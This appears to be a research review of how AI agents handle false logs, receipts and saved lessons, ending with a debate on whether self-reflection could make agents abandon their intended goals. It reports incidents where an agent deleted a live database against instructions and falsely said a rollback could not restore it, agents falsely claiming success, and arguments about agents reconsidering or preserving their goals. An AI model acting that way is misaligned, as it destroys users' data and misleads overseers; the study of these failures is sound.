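|---|---|
| Original log, with the error | 50.1% |
| Log rewritten as if the agent had stored the correct value | 43.7% |
| Original log plus a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| Original log plus a truthful note about the error | 65.8% |

The truthful note identified the mistaken action, gave the correct value and stated that the plan still contained the wrong one. The empty note had the same length and position, so the comparison between the two excludes any effect of simply adding a message. The researchers also padded the original and rewritten logs to equal length. They then compared each edit with its own control:

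$$(65.8 - 50.6) - (43.7 - 50.1) = 21.6 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The difference was positive for both models. The presence of the correct value can't explain it, because both edits showed the models that value. If the models simply copied what they saw, the rewritten log should have helped.

Of the 6.4-point loss, 2.3 points came from the rewritten entry and 4.1 came from other entries. A model may use the log to see what work remains and not return to an entry shown as finished, but this doesn't explain the loss from other entries well.

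The two edits differed in source as well as truth. The truthful note came in a user's message and left the error visible, while the rewritten log showed the correct value as the agent's own work. The experiments on self-correction showed that models often correct a user's error more readily than their own, so the source may explain part of the gap. To separate the effects of truth and source, the researchers would need to test a false note and a truthful change to the original entry.

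It is also unclear whether a note helps with entries other than the one it names. The named entry accounted for 11.6 points of the 15.2-point gain. In the 47 states where the named entry was not scored, the note seemed to help GPT-5.5 and harm Claude Sonnet 5. The step limit stopped 71% of the continuations, but it doesn't explain the whole result, because the difference between the edits was already 26 points after six steps.

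In a follow-up, a note with only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A warning that the value was wrong had no clear effect when it didn't include the correct one. In ordinary use, a harness rarely has the correct value, so it may not be able to write the kind of note that helped most.

Another follow-up varied which entry the log falsely showed as correct and which entry the researchers had repaired. When the two matched, the models did 4.6 points better on the remaining entries than when they didn't. No log gave the correct values for those remaining entries, so the models could not have copied them. The result suggests that a false entry leads models to direct their effort to the wrong place. However, the follow-up was incomplete, and the effect came mainly from one of the two entries tested.

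### When a receipt is false

In the second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied the state of the database independently of the log. They paused agents in 65 AppWorld tasks just after a change to a database, such as saving a draft email. They then gave the next model either the original success receipt or a failure receipt, and set the database to its state before or after the change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued every task twice from each combination of receipt and database state, giving 1,040 runs. The table shows how often they completed the whole task.

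| Receipt | Change absent from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

A success receipt therefore lowered the completion rate by 16.9 points when it was false and raised it by 10.4 when it was true. The difference between these effects is

$$(48.9 - 38.5) - (28.5 - 45.4) = 27.3 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The models repeated the request in 53% of runs when the receipt was false and 10% when it was true, so they often discovered the problem, but not always. If they had trusted the receipts completely, they would never have repeated a change after a success receipt. The two rows should have been about the same if the models had ignored the receipts and always checked the database.

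False failure receipts sometimes led to a different problem, duplicate records. In the 40 tasks where the original change added a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt. The rates for GPT-5.5 were 19% and 11%, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents create the same kind of duplicates after timeouts.

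The researchers repeated the experiment with six more models. The table shows how many points a success receipt added to or subtracted from the completion rate.

| Model | Change absent | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −26 | +13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8 | +8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −44 | +16 |
| Grok 4.6 | −29 | +15 |
| GPT-5 | −10 | +5 |
| GPT-5 mini | −15 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | −42 | +18 |
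| GPT-4o mini | +2 | +3 |

The difference between the columns was statistically significant for seven models at the usual 95% level, and for six at the stricter level the researchers used for their main result. GPT-4o mini, the only model without a significant difference at either level, repeated the request in over half of its runs whatever the receipt or the database contained, so it may have made little use of the receipt. The table can't be used to rank the models by how easily a false receipt misleads them, because their overall completion rates also differed.

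The wording of the receipts may account for part of the effect. The failure receipt stated explicitly that no data had changed, while the success receipt was the app's ordinary confirmation. A related experiment on AgentCE-Bench found a much smaller difference, 3.9 points. The researchers created the false receipts themselves, so the results show the effect of a mismatch but not how often mismatches occur.

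Nobody has yet tested a complete compaction system in this way, but the results give a reason to be careful about cleaning a history to prevent self-conditioning. If the harness removes an error from the log but not from the world, the agent may lose the information it needs to repair the error.

### Two incidents in July 2025

Two widely reported accidents show how an agent can damage real data by acting on a single unchecked belief. In the first, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to rename a folder and move its files into a new one. Vanlightly's *Remediation* reconstructs the events, quoting Gupta's own post. The command to create the new folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked, moving the files one by one to a folder that did not exist. It then listed the old folder, found it empty and declared this stage complete.

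The moves overwrote all but one of the files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. This can happen because some move commands treat a missing destination folder as a new name for the file. Each file then gets the same name and replaces the one before it.

The agent did check the world, but it looked in the wrong place. The source folder would have been empty whether or not the files had arrived safely. If the agent had looked for the new folder before moving anything, it would have found that the folder was missing. Moving one file and opening it at its destination would also have exposed the problem, with two extra commands.

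In the second incident, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, after he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier checkpoint, could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

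Reading Replit's documentation would have corrected the agent's claim. According to a passage quoted in The Stack, a rollback reverses database changes and restores the agent's conversation to the earlier point, so the agent would then need a note about the deletion, as after other rewinds. SaaStr reported that Replit later gave its agent access to the company's internal documentation. SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive announced a separation between development and live databases.

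### The harness's log and the model's account

Both agents gave explanations of what had gone wrong. In a copy of its apology on the discussion site frontpage, Gemini CLI guessed that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently" and said the files were in "an unknown location". If the incident database is right, most of the files no longer existed. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", according to SFist. A person might explain such a mistake that way, but it is not evidence of what happened inside the model.

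The harness's log is better evidence of what the agent did than the model's account, because the model can't add an action it never took to the log. Gupta published what appears to be the complete terminal record, so others can check the apology against the commands. But a harness log contains only the actions that pass through the harness, a receipt in it may be false, and it rarely shows why the agent acted. A model's account can supply reasons, but it needs checking against the log.

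Asking another model to read the transcript is an unreliable check. Advani had five models judge whether customer-service agents had succeeded, and scored how well they separated false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple program that counted words and phrases scored 0.83 on new tasks, though unlike the judges, it was trained on labelled examples.

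Advani also reports a score of 0.54 for judges that read only the sequence of AppWorld calls. This score is less informative because the test compared runs where agents falsely claimed success with runs where they admitted failure. All of these runs had failed, so a perfect judge of success would have given both groups the same answer.

### How people reconstruct their own actions

People also give confident accounts of things they never did. Mazor, Seghezzi and Manohar (2026), in *Remembering what you did*, propose that people recall their actions by combining a memory trace with a model of how they usually behave. In symbols,

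$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{trace}) \propto P(\text{trace} \mid \text{action})\, P(\text{action} \mid \text{self-model}).$$

Someone looking for lost keys may faintly remember leaving them in the bedroom but search the kitchen first, because they usually leave them there. When a memory is weak, people rely mostly on their self-model, which in this case is their knowledge of their own habits. This reduces how much they need to remember, but it can produce a confabulation, a false memory that the person believes.

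One patient, B.E., was a shopkeeper who used to earn extra money by counting stock for other shops. After a brain operation, he repeatedly described recent stock counts that had not happened, some at shops where he had never worked. Healthy people make milder errors of this kind. In a puzzle experiment that Mazor and colleagues describe, participants were more likely to falsely remember a move if it would have led towards the goal.

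An agent that reports a refund it never made is similar in one respect, because its report describes what would normally happen in a successful run. But the review is about people, and it proposes a framework for explaining existing findings. It doesn't show that language models have a self-model of this kind. Unlike B.E., an agent can also check an exact record of its actions if its harness stores one and lets the agent read it.

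The review also describes the opposite error. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder doubt that they have locked a door and check it repeatedly. An agent that never trusted its log would waste effort in a similar way.

### When should an agent look again?

Let $p$ be the probability that a log entry is wrong or outdated, $L$ the loss from acting on it if it is, $d$ the probability that a check would expose the problem, and $c$ the cost of the check. If the agent can avoid the loss once it finds the problem, checking is worthwhile when

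$$p\,d\,L > c.$$

Suppose listing a folder takes one step and always gives the right answer, while a false belief about the folder would waste 30 steps. The check is worthwhile if the chance that the belief is wrong is above about 3%. If the next action could destroy files that have no backup, the loss is much larger, so the agent should check even when an error is very unlikely.

The value of $d$ depends on the question. In the 393 runs where a receipt had confirmed a wrong value, reading the value back from the plan would have shown the same wrong value. The agent needed to compare it with the task's requirements. The best place to look therefore varies:

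| What the agent needs to know | Where to look | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What has it already tried? | The harness's log | Old entries take up context |
| What does a file contain now? | The file | One tool call, or more for a large file |
| Did a payment go through? | The bank's record | It may not show a recent payment yet |
| Is a stored value correct? | The requirements and the original source | The agent may have to repeat some work |
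| What did the user forbid? | The user's original messages | They take up context unless the harness keeps a short list |
| Can lost data be restored? | The list of backups and the documentation | A full test may require a trial restoration |

An agent can usually rely on the log for its own past commands and for the state of a file that it recently checked and nobody else can change. It should check the current state again before an action it can't undo, after a compaction or rewind, when other people or agents can change the same data, and when the only sign that a command succeeded is the absence of an error.

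If a check reveals a mismatch, the harness should keep the original entry and add a dated correction with what is true now and what still needs repair. For Gemini CLI, the correction might have read, "The new folder does not exist. Do not move any files until it does."

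## Do lessons saved from past tasks prevent repeated mistakes?

A correction in the log helps an agent only while the agent can read that log. Duan and colleagues suggest that an agent may reuse an earlier repair when a similar error occurs in the same run. But the next task usually starts with an empty context, so unless the harness saves something from the run, an agent that has just learned to check for a missing folder may make the same mistake the next day.

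### What can an agent keep?

The Alex Turner run, in which an agent renamed its own account and wrote to the wrong colleague, could leave several records for later tasks:

| Record | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log | Every action and result in the run | Long, and mostly irrelevant to the next task |
| Outcome | "Failed" | Gives no reason |
| Written lesson | "Look colleagues up in the directory before messaging them" | May be false or too general |
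| Procedure | A script that searches the directory and opens a chat | Breaks when the chat software changes |

A whole log contains the most evidence but soon takes up too much space. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, report that the failed runs and written reflections from 165 research questions would have filled their model's context more than ten times over. A lesson is much shorter, but like a compaction summary, it can leave out something important.

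To find relevant records, a harness usually converts each task description into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. For a new task, it finds the stored tasks with the closest embeddings and adds their records to the model's context. But tasks with similar descriptions may still need different methods.

### Reflexion

Many current systems build on a method that Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reflexion*. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator judges the attempt. If the attempt fails, a language model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the agent tries again with up to three such reflections in its context.

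In one household task, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, but went to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp. Knowing the lamp's location helped, but the order of the search made no difference, so a reflection can be useful even when its diagnosis is wrong. The location was useful only because the agent returned to the same room.

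With Reflexion, an agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. The method also solved 91% of the short Python programming problems in HumanEval, a record in 2023, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

These gains depended on a reliable signal of success or failure. Shinn and colleagues removed parts of the method on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Version | Problems solved |
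|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| Reflections without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflections | 60% |
| Tests and reflections | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its program was already correct, and it sometimes damaged working code. The gaps between 52%, 60% and 68% are only four problems each, but another result also suggests that reliable tests matter. On a second set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Reflexion solved slightly fewer problems in this second set than GPT-4 alone. For research questions, the feedback came from comparing each answer with the correct one, which an ordinary user would not have.

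### Lessons for other tasks

Reflexion repeats the same task, whereas later methods try to carry lessons over to new tasks. *ExpeL* (2023) describes an agent that compares a failed run with a successful run of the same task, and also looks for patterns across successful runs of different tasks. It keeps an editable list of the resulting insights. For a new task, the agent receives these insights and logs of successful runs on similar tasks.

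In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) save each lesson as a title, a one-sentence description and the reasoning behind it. The agent learns from both successes and failures, and a language model, not a human, judges whether each run succeeded. On web tasks, the saved lessons raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. On a set of shopping tasks, the success rate was 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% when lessons from failures were added.

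The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's success rate changed little. The method can therefore tolerate some wrong verdicts on average, but false lessons could still do serious harm on particular tasks without changing the average much.

A higher success rate also doesn't show that an agent has stopped repeating its mistakes. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes an agent that attempted 500 tasks, updating its lessons along the way, and failed 142. Of these, 115 (81%) closely resembled at least one later failure. More might have recurred without the lessons, but saving a lesson did not guarantee that the agent would avoid the mistake.

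### What a false lesson can do

*Hippo* (2026) gives an example of a false lesson. An agent had to find code repositories with more than 100 stars that a user had contributed to. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A". The program that wrote the lessons had access to this answer, and it produced a lesson that advised returning "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The agent retrieved this lesson in three related tasks that did have matching repositories, and it answered "N/A" in all eight attempts at each.

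A later version of the program had no access to the answer and excluded lucky successes. Its lesson was that the agent should open its list of projects, sort them by stars and check the counts. The agent then succeeded in all eight attempts at each task. Because both changes were made together, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

Removing a false lesson can help. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent in a building game had noted that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. After researchers erased this note from its memory file, the agent built taller towers. In *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), an agent with a wrong lesson in its context made the corresponding error in 50% of 60 runs and completed the task in 40%. Without the lesson, it made the error in 30% and completed the task in 55%.

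### How a deleted rule can return

Deleting a false lesson may not be enough if agents have already acted on it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this problem error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Suppose the agent in the Alex Turner run had received the right answer by luck and saved the rule "to reach a colleague, give your account their name". Later agents retrieve the rule and rename their accounts. Some also get an answer by luck, and their logs are saved as successes. Even if an engineer then deletes the rule, a model that extracts lessons from the successful logs can write it again, because many of those logs show agents renaming their accounts.

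Wang and colleagues divide the process into three probabilities. Let $q$ be the chance that the logs chosen for a new lesson include one from an agent that had a faulty rule in its context. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the new lesson is then faulty, and $\eta$ the chance that the harness stores it. The chance that all of this happens is

$$q\,\alpha\,\eta.$$

With illustrative values of 50%, 40% and 90%, the chance is 18% each time the harness writes a lesson. Deleting the old rule leaves the affected logs in place. Excluding those logs would lower $q$, and checking lessons before storing them would lower $\eta$.

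### Writing new guidance for each task

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which sets $\eta$ to zero. The harness keeps logs and outcomes but stores no lessons. For each task, it retrieves similar runs and either shows them to the agent directly or has a model write guidance from them. It discards the guidance after the task. The design has four modes:

| Mode | Runs retrieved | What the agent receives |
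|---|---|---|
| None | Up to five similar runs | The logs and their outcomes |
| Imitation | Up to five successes | Actions that worked and when to use them |
| Strategic | Up to five successes | A plan with subgoals |
| Corrective | Up to five failures and, if available, one success | Mistakes to avoid, with reasons |

To choose a mode, the harness normally looks up the ten most similar past tasks and gives each mode the score

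$$\hat r + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks it looked up and $n$ is the number in which it used that mode. The average reward $\hat r$ counts 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if the harness had to make an extra model call to write guidance. Similar and recent tasks count more. The second term favours modes that the harness has rarely tried, so that it doesn't settle too early on one that happened to work.

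Wang and colleagues illustrate the corrective mode with an invented task, heating an egg and putting it on a table. In the retrieved logs, one agent tried to heat food it wasn't holding, another put food on the table before heating it, and a third searched cupboards for a microwave that was in plain view. The guidance warns against all three mistakes. Afterwards, the harness keeps the log of the new run and deletes the warnings.

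### Results with and without stored lessons

Wang and colleagues tested the design with three models on household, shopping and science tasks. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. The researchers then froze its memory and tested it on different tasks. The table shows selected success rates and the average over all nine combinations of model and task type.

| Model and tasks | No memory | Reflexion | ExpeL | Logs only | Lessons only | Logs and lessons | Anti-Persistence |
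|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 29.3% | 46.7% | 7.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 70.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 4, household | 72.7% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 4, science | 44.2% | 44.5% | 51.3% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average of all nine | 40.6% | 52.9% | 45.0% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

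Anti-Persistence did best in seven of the nine combinations. Both exceptions were with Gemma 4, where Reflexion did slightly better on household tasks and storing both logs and lessons did better on science tasks. The same method of saving lessons can help one model and badly harm another. On household tasks, ExpeL raised Qwen's success from 70.4% to 88.0% but reduced Llama's from 29.3% to 7.2%.

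An agent that stored only lessons did better than one with no memory in all nine combinations, despite the paper's title. An agent that stored only logs usually did better still, and adding lessons to the logs lowered the average from 53.5% to 49.3%.

A more direct test compared Anti-Persistence with a version that stored its guidance for later tasks. Storing the guidance lowered Llama's success from 54.7% to 26.7% on household tasks and from 46.3% to 34.0% on shopping tasks. Qwen's success fell from 96.0% to 92.7% on household tasks and from 54.0% to 47.3% on shopping tasks.

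### Does error reproduction explain the harm?

The comparison shows that stored guidance can do harm. The agent may be repeating saved errors, but guidance written for one task may also suit the next task badly, which would lower success even if the agent never reused a false rule.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs that harmful lessons lead to new harmful ones by tracing new lessons back to older ones. They flagged a lesson as harmful if runs that retrieved it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than runs that didn't. In most of the six settings, a new lesson was more likely to be flagged if it came from the logs of agents that had read a flagged lesson. The largest difference was 55 percentage points.

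This pattern fits error reproduction but doesn't prove it. A harmless lesson can be flagged if agents retrieve it mainly for hard tasks, and lessons written from those tasks may be flagged for the same reason. A stronger test would be to plant a false rule in one of two otherwise identical agents, delete it after several rounds, and check whether that agent writes it again.

Two smaller experiments complicate the explanation. On 30 tasks in simulated everyday apps, correct lessons raised Qwen's success rate from 23.0% without lessons to 40.0%, while false ones did little immediate harm, lowering it to 20.0%. In the other experiment, GPT-5.5 checked lessons for shopping tasks before the harness stored them. This raised the success rate of an agent that relied on stored lessons from 38.7% to 46.0%. However, adding the selected lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0%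 to 44.0%, so even lessons that pass a check can interfere with guidance written for the current task.

Anti-Persistence leaves some of the feedback in place. Its temporary guidance still influences the agent's actions, and the logs of those actions remain available for later tasks.

### Lessons that were once true

A lesson can also become false after the agent saves it. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six models with simulated calendar, task-list and email services that changed without warning. In one case, the calendar renamed its participant field from "attendees" to "guests". The tool's description gave the new name, but an agent that had used "attendees" before used it again. The service ignored the unknown field and created an event with no participants, and the agent reported success.

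Outdated experience did the most harm when the documentation didn't fully explain the tool. In those cases, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, agents with current experience in 100%, and agents with outdated experience in 23%. Experienced agents rarely checked whether anything had changed. At most 6% of their runs included a search of the documentation before the first attempt to change something.

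More experience made the problem worse. When the experience was kept in the conversation, the success rate after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten. Memory files, retrieved notes and saved scripts also caused failures, though somewhat fewer. An update notice and a version number barely helped. Telling the agent to read back the stored result raised success from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation and from 46% to 91% with complete documentation. However, this took more than twice as many model calls as a task with up-to-date experience.

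### Training lessons into the model

Another approach is to change the model's weights, so that the agent doesn't have to read every lesson. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, train a model partly on its own judgements of its past attempts. After each training attempt, the model writes a lesson, predicts whether it succeeded and estimates the share of the task it completed, $\phi$. The reward for the attempt then includes a bonus of

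$$\max(0,\ \phi - \Phi),$$

where $\Phi$ is the model's best average success rate so far on that task. An agent that finds the right product but fails to buy it can thus earn some reward, but only if its estimated progress exceeds what it usually achieves. In one version, the model also earns a reward for judging correctly whether it succeeded. Training still needs an outside signal of success.

With a small Qwen model, this version raised success on shopping tasks to 82.3%, from 66.9% under ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed the saved lessons at test time, the model still reached 77.1%, so about two-thirds of the gain did not depend on reading them.

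Zhang and colleagues also found that success depends on which lessons are retrieved. In a version without the progress bonus, retrieving lessons by similarity alone lowered average success from 74.7% to 70.1%, though results varied widely between runs. Success rose to 78.6% when the harness also selected lessons based on how useful they had been and sometimes tried rarely used ones.

Kansal and colleagues store each lesson in a small set of extra weights called an adapter. After a failure, the model generates up to 24 examples of better behaviour and trains an adapter on them, while its original weights stay fixed. The harness loads the adapter when the agent fails at the same task or a similar one.

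Their study also measures directly whether repairs last. The researchers gave an agent three further encounters with each of 185 tasks it had failed, with up to two attempts per encounter:

| Result | Retrying without lessons | Using adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first encounter | 42 tasks (22.7%) | 52 tasks (28.1%) |
| Solved at all three encounters | 18 tasks (9.7%) | 35 tasks (18.9%) |

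The adapters nearly doubled the number of lasting repairs, but the agent still failed at least once on 81% of the tasks. In normal use, the original model tries every task first, and the harness loads an adapter only after that attempt fails. The lesson can therefore help the agent recover from a repeated mistake, but not prevent it.

### When do saved lessons help?

Suppose a lesson is right for the current task with probability $p$. Let $G$ be the increase in the chance of success if it is right, and $L$ the decrease if it is wrong. Reading the lesson helps on average when

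$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues give very different thresholds:

| Situation | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Lesson must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated everyday apps | 17 points | 3 points | 15% of the time |
| Changed tools, incomplete documentation | 37 points | 40 points | 52% of the time |
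| Changed tools, complete documentation | At most 12 points | At least 39 points | 76% of the time or more |

These are rough estimates from particular models and tasks, but they show that a saved lesson is most useful when the agent can't easily find the same information elsewhere. If a tool has complete, current documentation available, the agent should usually read that instead of relying on a saved lesson.

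A lesson is more likely to be right if a reliable test, not just the agent's opinion, showed whether the original run succeeded. Comparing a failed run with a successful one also helps. In RetroAgent, this reduced the share of lessons with invented claims from 8.8% to 3.8% for failed runs, as judged by GPT-4o. The lesson should describe a procedure and when it applies, since an answer such as "N/A" may be correct only for the original task.

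The harness should also record which runs produced each lesson, which later runs used it, and how those later runs ended. It could then stop retrieving lessons that rarely help. If a lesson proves false, the harness could delete it and avoid drawing new lessons from the runs that used it.

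## What does this kind of self-monitoring mean for alignment?

An agent that can discard a false lesson or a failing plan may also be able to question the goals its developers intended it to pursue. This matters for alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue those goals. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), Lucassen argues that the same ability to step back that helps an agent recover from a failing approach could lead it to abandon its intended goals.

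### From a failing plan to a questioned goal

The argument has four steps:

1. An agent can't complete long tasks without stepping back.
2. Stepping back is a general skill, so an agent that learns it in some kinds of task will use it in others.
3. Its simplest general form is to step back whenever reconsidering one's priorities would change the plan. An agent that works this way may come to reconsider the goal of following instructions.
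4. If the agent's alignment doesn't survive that reconsideration, the agent becomes misaligned.

An agent needs to step back often enough to abandon its first approach when it is going badly, but not so often that it tries many approaches and finishes none. Lucassen's example of a good balance is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It explores a line of play for as long as it looks promising, then switches to another.

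To show how general the skill is, Lucassen lists six uses of it within half a minute. They include giving up on a proof technique, leaving the maths problems to get a snack, and fetching a phone to use as a torch after failing to find the light switch. Almost every task calls for this skill, so training would give an agent a lot of varied practice in it.

The rule in step 3 describes the ideal time for an agent to step back and review its priorities. If $g$ is the agent's current subgoal and $g^*$ is the one it would choose if it reviewed its priorities now, it should step back exactly when $g^* \neq g$. Stepping back sooner wastes time because the review changes nothing, and stepping back later wastes work on an approach that a review would have led the agent to drop.

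In the Alex Turner run, an agent messaged the wrong colleague and waited for a reply. The run is an example of what such reviews could lead to. The table lists the agent's goals from most immediate to most basic.

| Goal | Why the agent has it | What it might do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a reply | To learn where the repository is | Check who received the message |
| Learn the location from Alex Turner | To clone the repository | Search the company's code site |
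| Clone the repository | To start the server | Look for an existing copy |
| Start the server | The user asked for it | Ask whether something else would do |
| Do what the user asks | Training | Unclear |

Reconsidering any of the first four goals could help the user. The last goal is different because it comes from the model's training, and the agent may find no reason for it in its context.

Lucassen calls alignment "unreflective" if it would not survive value-reflection, which means looking for conflicts among one's values and revising them. By definition, an agent with such alignment would change its plans if it reflected on its values, so the rule directs it to do so.

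Lucassen thinks most alignment work aims for unreflective alignment and that this is probably the right aim. Alignment that survives reflection is much harder. Developers would have to either specify an AI's values very precisely, because it would resist later changes, or give it a delicate set of preferences that kept it willing to accept correction. But unreflective alignment requires developers to stop the AI from thinking certain thoughts.

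### How strong are the steps?

Some agents kept waiting or retrying without reviewing their plans, which fits the claim that long tasks require stepping back. Lucassen nevertheless treats the claim as uncertain. An AI might instead complete long tasks by making very good choices from the start or by working extremely fast, though Lucassen finds both possibilities hard to believe.

The claim that the skill generalizes widely has less support. In Tsui's tests, models that corrected an error in a user's message often failed to correct the same error in their own answers. The agents that Rahman and colleagues studied mostly noticed mistakes after an error message. These results suggest that noticing a mistake depends heavily on where and how it appears, although newer models may be more consistent.

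An agent also can't apply the rule about priorities directly, because it doesn't know whether a review would change its plan until it has done one. It has to learn signs that a review is worthwhile, such as a repeated error or a long period without progress. An agent that relies on these signs would have little reason to question its instructions while a task is going well.

However, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (Herd, 2025) describes how success could lead to the same question. Suppose an agent finishes sorting reviews of a product and asks why it did so. It was trying to judge the product because a user had asked it to. The agent could then deliver its answer, or it could ask why it follows users' requests. Herd finds it reasonable to expect the agent to deliver its answer in most cases, but not in every case forever.

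Reflection might also leave the agent's values intact, but Lucassen expects training to produce rules of thumb that sometimes conflict, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and expects an agent that resolves these conflicts to behave very differently. The main support for this is an analogy with people, many of whom would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from a group towards one person but would not push someone off a bridge to stop it. People who try to make such intuitions consistent sometimes reach conclusions far from common sense.

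In a comment on Lucassen's post, Jeremy Gillen, who co-wrote the argument about unforeseen obstacles, agreed with the first three steps but found this last one weak. He thinks the danger comes less from conflicting values than from goals that training shaped wrongly for unfamiliar situations. An agent that keeps failing will consider increasingly unusual options, so it is likely to reach those situations.

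Another argument is that agents tend to preserve their values. Larsen summarises it in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* with an AI that wants many paperclips and has a reason to keep that desire, because it would expect to get fewer paperclips without it. In *Context dependent consequentialism*, a 2024 dialogue with mattmacdermott, however, Gillen claims that goals that apply only in some contexts are unstable under reflection. Both could be right, but about different goals. So it matters whether the agent strongly values following instructions or training has only given it a habit of following them in certain situations.

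### Do people question their goals?

Lucassen doubts the argument for several reasons. All four steps have to hold, and if each had an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole argument would have only a 41% chance. Claims that an AI must have certain human-like abilities also seem to have a poor record, though Lucassen searched for ten minutes without finding a concrete example of a failed one.

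Human behavior gives the strongest reason to doubt that agents that correct small errors will also reconsider their larger aims. People are good at changing their approach to small problems, but they often don't question what they are working toward. They follow default paths and put years into projects that no longer serve a purpose, yet they still do useful work. If AI systems have the same weakness, developers could perhaps keep them on track fairly easily, even if the systems were as capable as very capable humans.

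Gillen replied that people do often leave their default paths, and that stepping back usually follows a failure. Most life plans are fairly easy to carry out, so they rarely fail in a way that forces a person to rethink them. Difficult research fails often and completely, and it is the kind of work people want from advanced AI.

A simple calculation shows how much the difficulty of the work could matter. Suppose an agent drops a goal after three approaches to it have failed, then tries another way to reach the goal above, and so on. If $f_k$ is the chance of failure at level $k$ and attempts are independent, then

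$$f_{k+1} = f_k^3.$$

| What fails | Easier work | Harder work |
|---|---|---|
| A single approach | 50% | 90% |
| The goal it serves | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| The goal above that | 0.2% | 38.7% |
| The next goal up | About 1 in 134 million | 5.8% |

In this example, failures almost never reach the top goal on easier work, but they do in about one in 17 harder tasks. Real attempts are not independent because they often share a false assumption, which would make failure at the higher levels more likely in both columns.

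Lucassen conceded that Gillen's point significantly weakened the comparison with people. Lucassen had planned to answer that failures in alignment research had never raised the question of whether to do such research at all, but realised this was untrue. Lucassen still thought the concession added work more than it changed the strategy. Developers would have to block more attempts at dangerous reflection, but the strategy would fail only if the AI kept increasing its efforts to get around the block, or if blocking made the AI useless. Gillen went further and concluded that the approach isn't worth pursuing for large-scale thinking.

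### Noticing small mistakes quickly and large ones slowly

In the same exchange, Lucassen suggested training agents to notice mistakes near the bottom of their stack of goals faster than mistakes near the top. Developers would create practice tasks with planted mistakes and train the agent to catch only those near the bottom. They would treat fast recognition of mistakes near the top as a dangerous capability. The agent would quickly correct a wrong command but might spend a long time on a bad plan, so someone would occasionally have to restart it.

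A commenter objected that this would limit the agent to moderately difficult problems, since an agent that can't notice its past mistakes is seriously handicapped. Wang, Wen and colleagues' analysis of failed runs supports the objection, because in most of those runs the fault was fairly high in the stack, for example in the plan.

The objection is weaker for mistakes that are old but small. The agent that built a website in the wrong folder, for example, could have corrected its early mistake without questioning its purpose. Training could in principle teach an agent to search far back in its log without teaching it to reconsider its highest goals, though it is less clear that developers could keep these two skills separate.

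In a later discussion, Gillen accepted that a block on high-level reflection is possible but doubted that ordinary training could make it reliable. The block would have to keep working after an agent had spent six months on an apparently impossible problem, even while the block was hindering a solution. Gillen thought developers would need to understand the model's internal workings deeply to build a block that reliable.

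### Tests of stepping back and reflection

Lucassen's original post proposed a test of whether an agent steps back at the right times. A researcher copies the agent in the middle of a task and has one copy review its priorities. If the review changes the plan, the agent should have stepped back at that point; otherwise, it was right to continue. Repeating the test on unfamiliar tasks would show how far the skill generalises.

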